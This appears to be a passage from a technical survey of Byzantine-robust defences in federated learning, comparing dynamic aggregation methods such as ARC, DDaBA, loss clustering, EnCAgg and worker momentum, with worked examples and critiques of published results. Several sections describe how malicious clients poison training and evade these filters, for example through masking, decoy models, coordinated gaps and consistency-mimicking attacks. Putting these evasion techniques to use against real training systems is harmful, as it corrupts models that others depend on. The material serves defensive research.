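Allouah and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with three malicious clients and ten honest ones whose data differed greatly. A fixed limit of 2 protected the model well against sign flipping but failed completely against label flipping, while ARC helped against both.

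They also proved that clipping updates at any fixed limit before aggregation destroys the aggregation rule's robustness guarantee. If all the honest updates are identical and have length 10, their variance is zero and a robust rule must return exactly that update, but a limit of 2 shortens it to length 2. ARC doesn't change these updates, and it at most triples the coefficient $\kappa$.

ARC is close to the boundary between static and dynamic defences. Its clipping threshold changes with every round's updates, but so do the cut-off values of a trimmed mean. If fixed cut-offs were considered the normal version of the trimmed mean, it would have to be called dynamic too, and which version is considered normal is a matter of convention.

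DDaBA, the filter that Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues proposed, is a clearer case. It measures each client's accuracy on a validation set and recalculates in every round how far a client may fall behind the best one, so the number of discarded clients varies. They also tested a version they call static, which drops any client whose shortfall is at least a quarter of the largest shortfall. But this cut-off changes from round to round with the largest shortfall, so by the second test this version is dynamic too.

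A server can recalculate a setting each round and still have no memory of earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues call a method permutation-invariant if shuffling the clients' names separately in each round doesn't change its result. They proved that for any such method there is a training problem on which malicious clients can keep it from reaching the best model, however long training lasts. Krum is permutation-invariant, with or without ARC. *Byzantine-Robust Muon* (2026), a study of robust training with momentum, points out that the proof doesn't mean every memoryless method fails on every problem.

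Worker momentum poses the opposite difficulty, since it has a memory but the server's rule stays fixed. Each client sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one, and the server combines these averages the same way every round. The effect of a gradient therefore depends on what that client computed earlier, which is enough to pass the replay test. If clients sent plain gradients, the server could compute the same averages itself and the trained model would be identical, so worker momentum is dynamic regardless of which machine stores the averages.

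A server can also change its rule without using any information about the clients. In *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022), the server draws a rule at random from a pool in each round. The same updates can then give different results, so this defence is dynamic, but it does not adapt.

*Deep Learning based Moving Target Defence for Federated Learning against Poisoning Attack* (2025) shows how much a defence can gain by adapting. One version of its defence blocked two or four of ten devices at random in each round, which on average would exclude 20% or 40% of the malicious ones. Another version chose which devices to block by predicting whether each was malicious, and it excluded 92% to 96% of the malicious models under one of the two attacks tested.

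### Four kinds of dynamic defence

Dynamic defences fall into four kinds, according to what the server revises and where it gets the information.

Some defences re-estimate a threshold, or the set of trusted clients, in each round. ARC and DDaBA do this, as do several defences described in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. FLAME, for instance, clips updates to the median length of that round's updates. In FLTrust, the server trains on a small clean dataset in each round. It then weights each client by how closely the direction of the client's update matches that of the server's, and gives no weight to clients whose updates point the opposite way.

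Others keep a memory of each client. FoolsGold adds up each client's updates over many rounds and reduces the weight of clients whose totals look too similar. In *Adaptive Federated Learning Defences via Trust-Aware Deep Q-Networks* (Palit, 2025), the server keeps an estimated probability that each client is malicious and revises it using Bayes' rule. Suppose the probability starts at 20%, and a suspicious update is twice as likely to come from a malicious client as from an honest one. One suspicious update raises the probability to 33%, and five in a row raise it to 89%. A server without memory would start from 20% each time, so the same five updates would never raise its estimate above 33%.

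A defence can have memory without tracking individual clients. Centred clipping keeps only the previous round's result. It doesn't record who sent what, so shuffling the clients' names doesn't change its output, and the proof by Karimireddy and colleagues applies to it as well as to Krum. They pair centred clipping with worker momentum, which does track each client.

The server can also pick its aggregation rule at random, as in MixTailor, or learn which rule to use. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) chooses among plain averaging, the median and Krum using three measurements of the current updates. It then scores its choice by the change in validation accuracy, minus a penalty for the computation the rule requires.

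| Kind | What the server revises | Information it needs | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-estimating thresholds or trusted clients | A limit, a cut-off or the current trust in each client | Current updates; for some defences, trusted data or a value for $f$ | ARC, FLAME, DDaBA, FLTrust |
| Keeping a memory of each client | A running average, record or score for each client | Past updates, and a way to recognise the same client in later rounds | Worker momentum, FoolsGold |
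| Drawing the rule at random | The rule | A pool of rules, secret random numbers and usually an upper limit on $f$ | MixTailor |
| Learning which rule to use | The rule, and estimates of how well each one works | A pool of rules and a score for past choices, usually from a validation set | FedStrategist |

The information in the third column is often hard to get. A server can't build a history of a client that appears only once, and a validation set requires trusted examples that resemble the clients' private data. Of the 17 defences Zhang and colleagues list, only three use information from past rounds, and only FLTrust relies on clean data at the server.

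One defence can belong to several kinds. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) describes a defence for radar images that gives each client a health score based on its behaviour over time and also adjusts the thresholds the score depends on. Palit combines client memory with a learned policy that raises, lowers or holds each client's trust score.

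Some definitions of a dynamic defence are narrower. Palit describes FLTrust as relying on static measures, because it evaluates each round separately. *Dynamic Meta-Layer Aggregation for Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2026) contrasts static rules with systems that learn from feedback on the model's performance. Under these definitions, ARC and DDaBA would both be static.

### Dynamic attackers and changing identities

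The literature also calls attackers dynamic. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to stop attacks in which each malicious client decides separately in every round whether to poison its update or send an honest one to gain trust. With ten malicious clients, a round may contain from zero to ten poisoned updates. An adaptive attacker goes further and adjusts its updates according to what it observes about the training.

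Whether a defence is dynamic doesn't depend on how the attacker behaves. Krum is static even against malicious clients that keep changing their behaviour, and ARC is still dynamic when they only flip signs.

Dorfman and colleagues use "dynamic" in another sense, for settings in which the identities of the Byzantine clients change. Suppose 10 of 50 clients are Byzantine in every round. If they are always the same ten, the other 40 are always honest, and it is worth keeping records of how clients have behaved. If a different ten misbehave each time, every client may have been Byzantine at least once after five rounds, so a good record does little to predict what a client will do next.

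The attackers in *EnCAgg* don't create this problem for the theory. Byzantine clients can send honest updates, so a theorist can count all ten attackers as Byzantine throughout.

Karimireddy and colleagues showed that if the set of Byzantine clients can change in every round, no algorithm can guarantee convergence to the best model. Dorfman and colleagues developed a method that tolerates a limited number of changes. Over $T$ rounds, it converges almost as fast as the best methods for fixed identities if the number of rounds with a change grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. From here on, this report uses "dynamic" only for defences, "adaptive" for attackers that respond to what they observe, and "switching" for Byzantine clients whose identities change.

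### Attackers can influence what a defence adapts to

An attacker may try to influence whatever a defence adapts to. ARC, for example, sets its limit from the lengths of the current updates, some of which come from malicious clients. Suppose ten honest clients send updates of lengths 1, 2, 3, …, 10, three malicious clients also send updates, and ARC uses the length of the fifth-longest update as its limit. The limit is 9 if the malicious updates are all very long, but 6 if they are all very short. In the second case, ARC shortens four honest updates and leaves the malicious ones unchanged.

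The attacker can therefore move the limit only between 6 and 9. In ARC's formula, $k$ is always at least $f$, so the limit never exceeds the length of the longest honest update. A dynamic defence can rarely remove the attacker's influence, but a good one restricts it in this way.

Defences that use past rounds give the attacker other signals to imitate. FLDetector looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time, because an honest client computes all its updates from the same local data and a malicious one usually doesn't. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, defeated it with PoisonedFL, which pushes each parameter in the same direction every round so that its updates look consistent. They then designed a detector for unchanging directions and evaded it by reversing a small random share of the directions each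 round, which reduced the damage only slightly.

A system that learns which rule to use depends on its measurements in the same way. FedStrategist measures, among other things, how much the lengths of the updates vary, which exposes an attacker that scales up its updates. Haque and colleagues therefore also tested an attack that evades this measurement by matching the average length of the honest updates. Trusted data is harder to tamper with, since clients can't alter the server's validation set. But clients can still send updates that score well on that set, as model replacement does when it plants a backdoor.

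An attacker cannot influence a random draw as long as the server's random numbers stay secret. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues assume that the attacker knows every rule in the pool and sees all the honest updates, but cannot predict the draw. The server chooses the rule only after the updates arrive, and every rule is equally likely whatever the clients send.

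## Re-estimating each round which clients to trust

A server that doesn't know how many of its clients are malicious can try to work it out from each round's updates. Dynamic Defense Against Byzantine Attacks (DDaBA) does this with a validation set. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues first described it in 2020 and published it in a journal in 2022. They wanted a filter that needs no estimate of $f$, because Multi-Krum and Bulyan work well only when their settings suit the real number of malicious clients.

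### How DDaBA chooses clients

In every round, the server takes these steps.

1. It measures the accuracy $A_i$ of each client's model on the validation set.
2. It computes each client's gap to the best score, $X_i = \max_j A_j - A_i$, and the average gap $m$.
3. It discards every client whose gap is at least $3.03\,m$.
4. It averages the remaining models, giving double weight to clients whose gap is at most $0.105\,m$.

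Both multipliers come from an assumption about the gaps. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues expect honest models to move towards a common solution, so that most gaps are close to zero and only a few are large. They therefore treat the gaps as draws from an exponential distribution, in which the share of values above $x$ is $e^{-x/m}$. In such a distribution, a quarter of the values lie above $m\ln 4$ and three quarters lie above $m\ln\frac{4}{3}$. The distance between these two quartiles is $m\ln 3$. Tukey's rule, a common convention in statistics, treats a value as an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times this distance above the upper quartile, which gives

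$$X_i \;\ge\; m\ln 4 + 1.5\,m\ln 3 \;\approx\; 3.03\,m .$$

The top group is the lowest tenth of the same distribution, which ends at $m\ln\frac{10}{9} \approx 0.105\,m$.

Even if the assumption held exactly and every client were honest, 4.8% of the gaps would exceed the cut-off, since $e^{-3.03}\approx 0.048$. With 30 honest clients, the server would discard one or two per round on average.

The paper's formula for the double weight can't be right. If the top group has $T$ clients and the server keeps $R$ others, the formula gives the top group a combined weight of $2T/(2T-R)$. With 3 top clients and 22 others, this is $6/(6-22) = -0.375$, and a negative weight would push the shared model away from the best clients' models. The minus sign is almost certainly a misprint. With a plus sign, the combined weight is $6/28$, so each top client gets 1/14 of the total and each of the others 1/28,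 which is the doubling that Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues describe. Their pseudocode repeats the minus sign, and also uses the top group's threshold as the cut-off for discarding clients. Anyone rebuilding the method should follow the explanation in the paper's text. The researchers have also released an implementation, *S DDaBA*, for two federated-learning frameworks, Flower and Sherpa.ai.

### Outliers that hide one another

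Suppose 30 clients take part in a round. Three honest clients tie for the best score, the other honest clients score 2 percentage points below that, and the malicious ones score 65 points below it. The table shows what DDaBA does when five of the clients are malicious and when ten are.

| | 5 malicious clients | 10 malicious clients |
|---|---|---|
| Honest clients with gap 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Honest clients with gap 0.02 | 22 | 17 |
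| Malicious clients with gap 0.65 | 5 | 10 |
| Average gap | 0.123 | 0.228 |
| Cut-off | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Malicious clients discarded | 5 | 0 |
| Malicious share of the total weight | 0% | 20% |

The ten malicious clients are no better than the five were, but they raise the average gap so much that they pass the cut-off. Statisticians call this effect masking, where outliers distort the statistic that should expose them. The threshold for the top group also rises, from 0.013 to 0.024, so all 20 honest clients count as top clients. Each malicious client gets half the weight of an honest one, and the ten together control a fifth of the average, compared with a third under plain averaging. A fifth is still more than enough for an attacker who scales up the updates.

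The cut-off also fixes the largest share of malicious clients that DDaBA can handle. In the best case for the defence, all honest gaps are zero and a share $p$ of the clients is malicious, each with the same gap $g$. The average gap is then $pg$, and the server discards the malicious clients only if

$$g \ge 3.03\,pg, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad p \le \frac{1}{3.03} \approx 33\% .$$

The gap $g$ cancels out, so even terrible malicious models can get through. Unequal gaps can't raise the limit either, because if more than 33% of clients had gaps of at least 3.03 times the average, those gaps alone would add up to more than the total. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues don't state this limit, but it follows from their cut-off. With 30 clients, the server can discard at most nine. In the example above, where most honest clients have a small gap of their own, the limit falls to about 31%.

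Even below this limit, malicious clients can defeat the filter by coordinating. Suppose five of the 30 clients are malicious, each with a gap of 0.55. The cut-off is then 0.32, so the server discards all five. If three more malicious clients replace honest ones and send useless models with a gap of 0.85, the cut-off rises to 0.57. The server then discards those three but keeps the original five.

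### How DDaBA performed

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues trained image classifiers on three datasets. Fed-EMNIST contains handwritten digits, with one client for each writer. The researchers split Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, among 500 clients and CIFAR-10 among 100, and gave each of these clients images from only a few of the ten classes. Either 30 or 50 clients took part in each round.

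The malicious clients assigned random labels to their examples, added randomly generated images to their data, or sent random weights. In all three attacks they also used model replacement to scale up their updates, splitting a fixed total scaling factor among themselves. The table gives accuracy on Fed-EMNIST, first with 10 of 50 clients malicious and then in a harder test with 10 of 30.

| Accuracy (%) | Label flipping, 10 of 50 | Label flipping, 10 of 30 | Out-of-distribution data, 10 of 30 | Random weights, 10 of 30 |
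|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average, no attack | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
| Plain average | 40.1 | 35.6 | 43.9 | 9.9 |
| Trimmed mean | 83.7 | 62.6 | 57.8 | 10.0 |
| Median | 91.0 | 86.0 | 83.5 | 93.6 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=5$ | 91.9 | 93.4 | 93.7 | 93.5 |
| Multi-Krum, $m=20$ | 95.0 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 86.0 |
| Bulyan, $f=1$ | 58.1 | 47.6 | 50.1 | 10.0 |
| Bulyan, $f=5$ | 95.2 | 94.9 | 94.8 | 94.6 |
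| DDaBA | 96.4 | 42.4 | 48.2 | 10.0 |
| SDaBA | not tested | 96.5 | 96.5 | 96.3 |

With 10 of 50 clients malicious, DDaBA beat Bulyan by only about one percentage point when Bulyan had the right value of $f$. DDaBA's main advantage was that it didn't need this value to be set, whereas Bulyan fell to 58.1% with the wrong one. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues ran 27 tests across all three datasets with at most a fifth of the clients malicious. They report that DDaBA performed best in every test, but in their own figures the median did slightly better in two of them, both with random weights on CIFAR-10.

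DDaBA under attack was more accurate than plain averaging with no attacker in 21 of the 27 tests. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which also removes honest clients with poor models. The comparison somewhat overstates DDaBA's advantage, because plain averaging does badly when each client holds only a few classes. Multi-Krum with $m=20$, which needs no validation set, also beat attack-free averaging in all nine CIFAR-10 tests.

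DDaBA did little better than plain averaging when 10 of the 30 clients were malicious, one more than its filter can ever discard. One would expect a lead this small if the server kept all the malicious clients but reduced their weights.

Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues consider such a high share very unlikely, but random sampling will sometimes produce one. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server samples 30 clients per round, about one round in 16 will include ten or more malicious clients. A scaled-up attack can do serious damage in a single round.

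SDaBA, the version proposed for these extreme cases, sets its cut-off at a quarter of the largest gap and gives double weight to the top fifth of clients. In the example with ten malicious clients, the cut-off is 0.16, which excludes all ten. SDaBA has no limit on the share of clients it can discard, and its accuracy stayed above 96% under all three attacks.

The same feature makes SDaBA wasteful when there is no attack. If 3 honest clients have a gap of zero and the other 27 have a gap of 0.02, the cut-off is 0.005 and the server throws away 27 honest models. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues tested SDaBA only with 10 of 30 clients malicious, so their results don't show how much this lowers accuracy. An operator would need some idea of how many clients are malicious to choose between DDaBA and SDaBA, but DDaBA was supposed to remove the need to know this.

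The Multi-Krum results in the harder test also need some caution. The paper lists the same accuracies, to four digits, for $m=20$ and $m=25$ under all three attacks. With only 20 honest clients, $m=25$ must include at least five malicious updates, while $m=20$ can avoid them all. Identical results are therefore implausible, and one row is probably a copying error.

A more serious limitation is that none of the attacks was designed to evade detection. ALIE's updates would be much harder for DDaBA to catch because they stay close to the honest average. An average of many clients' models is often more accurate than any one of them, particularly when each client has only a few classes, so an ALIE model could score higher than most of the honest models and receive double weight.

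### What a validation set costs

The server needs labelled examples that resemble the clients' private data, but people usually choose federated learning because such data is hard to share. Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues argue that a validation set can be much smaller than a training set, and that experts could assemble one. Their own validation sets had 8,000 images for Fed-EMNIST and 2,000 for each of the other datasets. Scoring 30 models on 8,000 images takes 240,000 predictions per round.

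The validation images came from the datasets' standard test sets, and final accuracy was measured on the rest. The validation set therefore matched the final test data as closely as possible, which is the best case for the filter. A real server might have examples from only one hospital or country, while its clients come from many.

A mismatch of this kind harms honest clients with rare data. Suppose a validation set of 1,000 scans includes 20 of a rare disease, and one hospital specialises in that disease. Its model recognises 18 of the 20, while other models recognise 10, but it makes 29 more mistakes on the ordinary scans, so it scores 2.1 percentage points below the best model overall. If the other 29 hospitals are 0.5 points behind on average, the cut-off is about 1.7 points and the server discards the specialist's model. The server will probably keep discarding it in later rounds, so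 the shared model will not learn from the one hospital that specialises in the disease.

DDaBA can't distinguish a poor model from a malicious one, and its designers at first counted the removal of poor models as a benefit. In *RAB2-DEF*, some of them (Rodríguez-Barroso, Luzón and Herrera, 2024) later proposed a dynamic defence meant to treat honest clients with poor models fairly.

### Clipping without judging the clients

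ARC, the adaptive clipping method described earlier, needs a value for $f$, but it doesn't need a validation set or have to decide which clients to exclude. It only shortens updates before an ordinary robust rule combines them, so it never removes a client with unusual data from the calculation.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) show how hard it is to choose a fixed clipping limit instead in *Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning*, the final version of their work on ARC. They trained on handwritten digits with 15 clients and tried limits of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. With three malicious clients, a limit of 2 was best when the honest clients' data differed a lot, but a limit of 20 was much better when they differed even more. With four malicious clients, accuracy under the limit of 2 fell below 50%. ARC did about as well as the best fixed limit, or better, in every configuration.

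In each test, Allouah and colleagues ran five attacks, recorded the highest accuracy the model reached during training under each one, and reported the lowest of the five figures. González and colleagues build the same measure into their software library. The measure is strict because it uses the result for the most damaging attack, but generous because it uses the model's best round, which a server without trusted data can't identify.

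By this measure, ARC made the most difference when honest clients' data differed strongly. With ten honest clients, one malicious client and the most uneven split of the digits, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached only about 15% accuracy, even with the mixing step described earlier, but exceeded 85% with ARC. With three malicious clients, the trimmed mean with ARC still reached nearly 70%. When the data were more alike, ARC made little difference until at least five clients were malicious. With seven malicious clients and ten honest ones, it raised accuracy from below 40% to above 80%.

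The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 17 clients, one of them malicious. The figures for the median and Multi-Krum come from an earlier draft by Allouah and colleagues. All four rules include mixing.

| Lowest accuracy over five attacks (%) | Uneven data, no clipping | Uneven data, ARC | Very uneven data, no clipping | Very uneven data, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 51.6 | 67.8 | 40.7 | 60.5 |
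| Geometric median | 41.2 | 67.0 | 16.0 | 60.0 |
| Median | 43.4 | 69.4 | 13.7 | 62.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 50.9 | 68.7 | 40.5 | 59.9 |
| Plain average, no attacker | 76.5 | – | 70.0 | – |

Without clipping, the best and worst rules were up to 27 points apart in accuracy. With ARC's clipping they were within three points of each other, so in these tests whether the server clipped mattered more than which rule it used afterwards. Even so, a single malicious client among 17 lowered accuracy by 7 to 10 points.

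ARC's usual guarantee is no better than that of the rule it accompanies, so that guarantee can't explain these gains. Allouah and colleagues offer another explanation. They proved that when the server uses ARC, the combined update is never longer than the longest honest update, which ordinary robust rules don't ensure. If training starts from a good model, where the honest gradients are small, malicious clients therefore can't move it far in a single round.

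The theorem for ARC uses a more detailed description of heterogeneity than the one given earlier. The honest gradients' average squared distance from their mean can be as large as $G^2 + B^2\|\nabla\mathcal L_H\|^2$, so clients may disagree more when the model is far from a good solution. Then no method can cope in general when the share of malicious clients is $1/(2+B^2)$ or more, which is a third when $B=1$. If the size of the starting gradients has a known bound, ARC raises this threshold to one half. It also reduces the error when the share is just below $1/(2+B^2)$.

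However, the theorem guarantees the improvement in error only for a very narrow range of $f$. With $B=1$, that range is at most $n/7680$ wide, which is less than one client unless the system has thousands of them. The theorem therefore doesn't explain results with 11 or 17 clients, but another experiment supports the idea behind it. When Allouah and colleagues made the initial model worse by multiplying its parameters by factors of up to five, ARC's advantage shrank clearly at a factor of four and vanished at five, where accuracy was about 10% with or without ARC.

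ARC offers little protection against ALIE. The malicious updates are usually shorter than the honest ones, so ARC leaves them unchanged and any defence must come from the aggregation rule that follows.

### Splitting the clients by their loss

Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, returned to trusted data but dropped DDaBA's assumption about how the scores are distributed. Their server computes the loss of each client's model on its own trusted examples. Loss measures error and also reflects how confident the model was. The server then splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages those in the low-loss group.

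The server sorts the clients with 2-means clustering. It starts with the lowest and highest losses as the centres of two groups, assigns each client to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats until nothing changes. In the example where ten malicious clients got past DDaBA, applying this method to the accuracy gaps would separate all ten from the honest clients. It would work just as well with 20 malicious clients, and in principle with only one honest client, because only the distance between the two groups matters.

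Kritharakis and colleagues tested the method with ten clients, five of which turned malicious in round 15 of 50. The table compares the method with Multi-Krum, the strongest of the five other rules they tested.

| Average accuracy after the attack began (%) | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label flipping: loss clustering | 64.9 | 88.7 | 98.4 |
| Label flipping: Multi-Krum | 65.1 | 43.1 | 49.8 |
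| Sign flipping: loss clustering | 65.5 | 88.9 | 98.4 |
| Sign flipping: Multi-Krum | 65.5 | 88.8 | 98.3 |
| Added random noise: loss clustering | 64.9 | 88.9 | 98.3 |
| Added random noise: Multi-Krum | 65.4 | 88.7 | 98.3 |

The two methods were almost level in seven of the nine comparisons, with Multi-Krum slightly ahead in two of them. Loss clustering did much better only against label flipping on Fashion-MNIST and the digits. In those two cases, the malicious clients had all changed their labels in the same way, so their updates resembled one another as closely as the honest ones did. Multi-Krum, like any rule that relies only on the updates, couldn't reliably identify the honest group of five. The result therefore shows the value of trusted data more than that of this particular way of using it. On CIFAR-10, the server held about 5,000 trusted images, as many as each client had.

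Because the server splits the clients into two groups every round, it discards some honest clients even when there is no attack. In these tests, this made results at most 0.3 percentage points worse than plain averaging. But Kritharakis and colleagues gave every client similar data, so discarding a few clients lost very little information. They leave tests on clients with differing data to future work. An honest client with rare data could easily end up in the high-loss group.

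Masking is possible here too, and one client can be enough to cause it, because a loss usually has no upper limit. Suppose five honest clients have a loss of 0.3, four malicious clients have a loss of 2, and a fifth malicious client acts as a decoy by sending a model so bad that its loss is 100. The two centres start at 0.3 and 100. A loss of 2 is much closer to 0.3, so the four malicious clients are grouped with the honest ones. That group's centre then moves to 1.06, but the groups stay the same, and the server discards only the decoy. Kritharakis and colleagues assume that malicious clients act independently. This rules out planned decoys, but one client could still happen to send a much worse model than the others.

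The robustness argument covers a simpler method than the one tested. If the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss on its trusted data, that model's loss on the data is no higher than any honest model's. If the server's estimate of a model's true loss is never off by more than $\delta$, the chosen model's true loss is at most $2\delta$ above the honest models' average. This bound holds for any number of malicious clients, as long as at least one client is honest. It doesn't carry over directly to an average of several low-loss models, because some of them may be malicious, as in the decoy example.

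*FedGreed* (2025) describes another loss-based aggregation rule. The rule outperformed plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Multi-Krum in most of the attack scenarios tested.

### Clustering around known honest clients

EnCAgg, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, replaces trusted data with trusted clients. At least two clients must be known to be honest, perhaps because the operator runs them, and the server uses their updates as reference points.

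1. The server projects all the updates onto the two directions in which they vary most, turning each update into a point on a plane.
2. It lists the distances between the known honest clients' points and takes one from the short end of the list as a radius $\varepsilon$. With five known clients there are ten distances, and the default setting picks the second shortest.
3. It groups the points with DBSCAN, a method that starts a cluster wherever a point has enough neighbours within $\varepsilon$ and extends it from neighbour to neighbour. Isolated points belong to no cluster.
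4. It looks for the cluster that contains the two clients whose distance set the radius, or failing that, the cluster nearest to them. It discards the other clusters and keeps the isolated points for a second look.
5. A small neural network generates artificial points around the edge of the honest cluster, and the server runs DBSCAN again. The artificial points act as stepping stones that can connect isolated honest clients to the cluster.
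6. The server averages the original updates of the clients that are now in the honest cluster.

Since DBSCAN extends clusters from neighbour to neighbour, malicious clients could form a chain that leads away from the honest ones in small steps. EnCAgg prevents this by removing any member of the honest cluster that is more than $3\varepsilon$ from every known honest client. Because the radius comes only from known honest clients, malicious clients can't widen it as they can raise DDaBA's cut-off, but they can still influence the choice of the two directions.

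Zhang and colleagues tested EnCAgg against on-and-off versions of attacks designed to hide, including ALIE and Min-Max. On CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and no attack, EnCAgg reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 82.0% for plain averaging. The table shows the results under attack. FLGuardian, another defence, clusters updates layer by layer and treats the larger cluster as honest.

| Accuracy on CIFAR-10 (%) | ALIE, 10% malicious | Min-Max, 10% malicious | ALIE, 60% malicious | Min-Max, 60% malicious |
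|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 37.1 | 43.3 | 16.8 | 15.6 |
| Krum | 73.3 | 71.4 | 17.2 | 17.1 |
| FLTrust | 56.5 | 53.4 | 20.2 | 19.0 |
| FLGuardian | 80.4 | 80.1 | 16.6 | 16.6 |
| EnCAgg | 81.0 | 80.6 | 80.7 | 80.4 |

EnCAgg was only slightly better than FLGuardian with 10% of the clients malicious, but with 60% malicious, every other defence in the table failed and EnCAgg's performance hardly dropped. The results were similar on a news-recommendation dataset with 50 clients. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the model ranked an article the user clicked above one the user ignored; random ranking would score 50%. Under an attack designed for news recommendation, EnCAgg scored 65.3% with 5% of clients malicious and 62.3% with 80% malicious.

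EnCAgg was also tested against an attack designed specifically for it, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the method and the honest updates. Each malicious client starts from an honest update and adds a distortion at right angles to the two directions that the server examines. The malicious update looks honest in those two directions, but the server averages the full updates, including the distortion. With 10% of clients malicious, EnCAgg's accuracy was 97.5%. With 60% malicious, it was 94.7%, compared with 73.1% for plain averaging.

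The server weakens the attack by choosing the two directions afresh in each round. If the malicious clients all add a large distortion in the same hidden direction, the updates vary more along it, and it becomes one of the two directions that the server examines. If each client picks a different hidden direction, the distortions largely cancel out in the average. The attacker is therefore limited to modest distortions, although these can add up over many rounds.

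Zhang and colleagues conclude from their mathematical analysis that training can converge with any share of malicious clients, but this result depends on a demanding condition. If one malicious update gets past the defence in a round with 20 clients, the typical entry of the combined honest update must be about six times as large as the spread of all the updates along the second direction. The condition is least likely to hold near the end of training, when honest updates are small compared with their noise.

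Some parts of the design also contribute little. In a test on the news data with 10% of clients malicious, removing the network that generates artificial points lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points, while removing the projection onto two directions lowered them by about 0.7. The network keeps learning from round to round, so EnCAgg has some memory but stores nothing about individual clients.

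The experiments don show how much of EnCAgg's success comes from the clustering and how much from knowing some honest clients. The method allows the server to know up to half of the honest clients. With 60% of 20 clients malicious, that could be four of the eight honest ones. The server could then average only those four clients' updates, and no malicious client could influence the result. Zhang and colleagues use this as a fallback when the clustering fails, but they didn't include it among the defences they compared.

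## Remembering what each client did before

A malicious update can be too small to notice in any single round and still do serious damage when repeated over hundreds of rounds. Many defences can't prevent this because they ignore which client sent what in earlier rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved in 2021 that such methods, called permutation-invariant, have this limitation.

1. Honest clients estimate their gradients from small random batches of data, so their updates are noisy.
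2. A malicious client can send an update that is slightly wrong in a chosen direction and still looks like ordinary noise.
3. Over many rounds an honest client's noise averages out and a malicious client's error doesn't, but the server can see this only if it links each client's updates from round to round.
4. A server that ignores who sent what therefore can't remove the bias, however long training lasts.

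### Two problems that look the same

The proof constructs two training problems that produce the same messages but have different solutions. Suppose 600 clients train a model with a single parameter $w$. In the first problem, every client is honest, and its gradient in each round is $w-6$ with probability 1/60 and $w$ otherwise. The average gradient is $w-0.1$, so the best model is $w=0.1$.

In the second problem, 60 clients are malicious. The honest gradient is always $w$, so the best model is $w=0$. In each round, about ten of the malicious clients send $w-6$ and the rest send $w$. The attacker randomly varies how many send $w-6$, similar to the chance variation in the first problem.

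Either way, the server receives about ten copies of $w-6$ and 590 copies of $w$. A server that recorded which client sent each update could soon distinguish the two problems. After 20 rounds, about 170 different clients would have sent $w-6$ at least once in the first problem, but no more than 60 in the second. Without that record, the server can't choose between 0.1 and 0, even after more rounds, and settling on 0.05 would be wrong in both cases.

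The theorem states that for any permutation-invariant method there is a problem on which the expected loss after $t$ rounds satisfies

$$\mathbb E[\mathcal L(w_t)]-\mathcal L^* \;\ge\; c\cdot\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu},$$

where $c$ is a fixed constant, $f/n$ is the malicious share, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in an honest gradient, and $\mu$ is the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient grows as the model moves away from the best solution.

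The first two factors determine how far the attacker can shift the average. If a share $f/n$ of the messages lies $\sigma/\sqrt{f/n}$ away from the rest, the overall variance is still about $\sigma^2$, but the average moves by $b=\sigma\sqrt{f/n}$. Curvature determines how much this shift harms training. A constant shift $b$ moves the point where training settles by $b/\mu$ and raises the loss there by $b^2/(2\mu)$, so the same shift moves the model further when the loss is flatter. A client that quadruples its batch size cuts both $\sigma^2$ and the bound to a quarter.

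Karimireddy and colleagues' theorem establishes a fixed error for memoryless rules, which grows without limit only as the curvature approaches zero. This is weaker than their summary, which says that attackers can make such rules diverge. The theorem also requires at least $4(1+\ln t)$ malicious clients for $t$ rounds, which is 32 for 1,000 rounds. With five malicious clients, the theorem as stated covers only a single round, so it doesn't strictly apply to most experiments in this field.

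### Which defences the theorem covers

All the fixed rules at the start of this report are permutation-invariant. A server that draws a new rule at random each round is too, because the draw doesn't depend on who sent which update. In the two problems above, it would still receive the same messages and produce each result with the same probability.

Memory also doesn't help if the server only uses it to average a robust rule's results over several rounds, because those results already contain the malicious bias. To avoid the theorem's limit, the server needs information linked to particular clients or information from another source.

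The theorem assumes that the server learns about the problem only from the clients' gradients, so it doesn't cover DDaBA, FLTrust or loss clustering, which also use trusted data. In the example, gradients computed on trusted data would average $w-0.1$ in the first problem and $w$ in the second, so the server could tell the two apart. This alone doesn't prove that these defences work. The theorem doesn't cover EnCAgg either, because its server knows that certain clients are honest.

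*Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still cites the theorem as formal proof that replacing the average with a robust rule isn't enough.

### Worker momentum

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed is worker momentum, the running average that each client keeps of its gradients $g_i^t$:

$$m_i^t = \beta\, m_i^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\, g_i^t, \qquad m_i^0 = 0,$$

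with $\beta$ between 0 and 1. If $\beta=0.9$, the newest gradient has a weight of 10%, the one before it 9%, the one before that 8.1%, and so on. The last ten rounds carry about 65% of the weight, so researchers describe this as averaging over roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ rounds.

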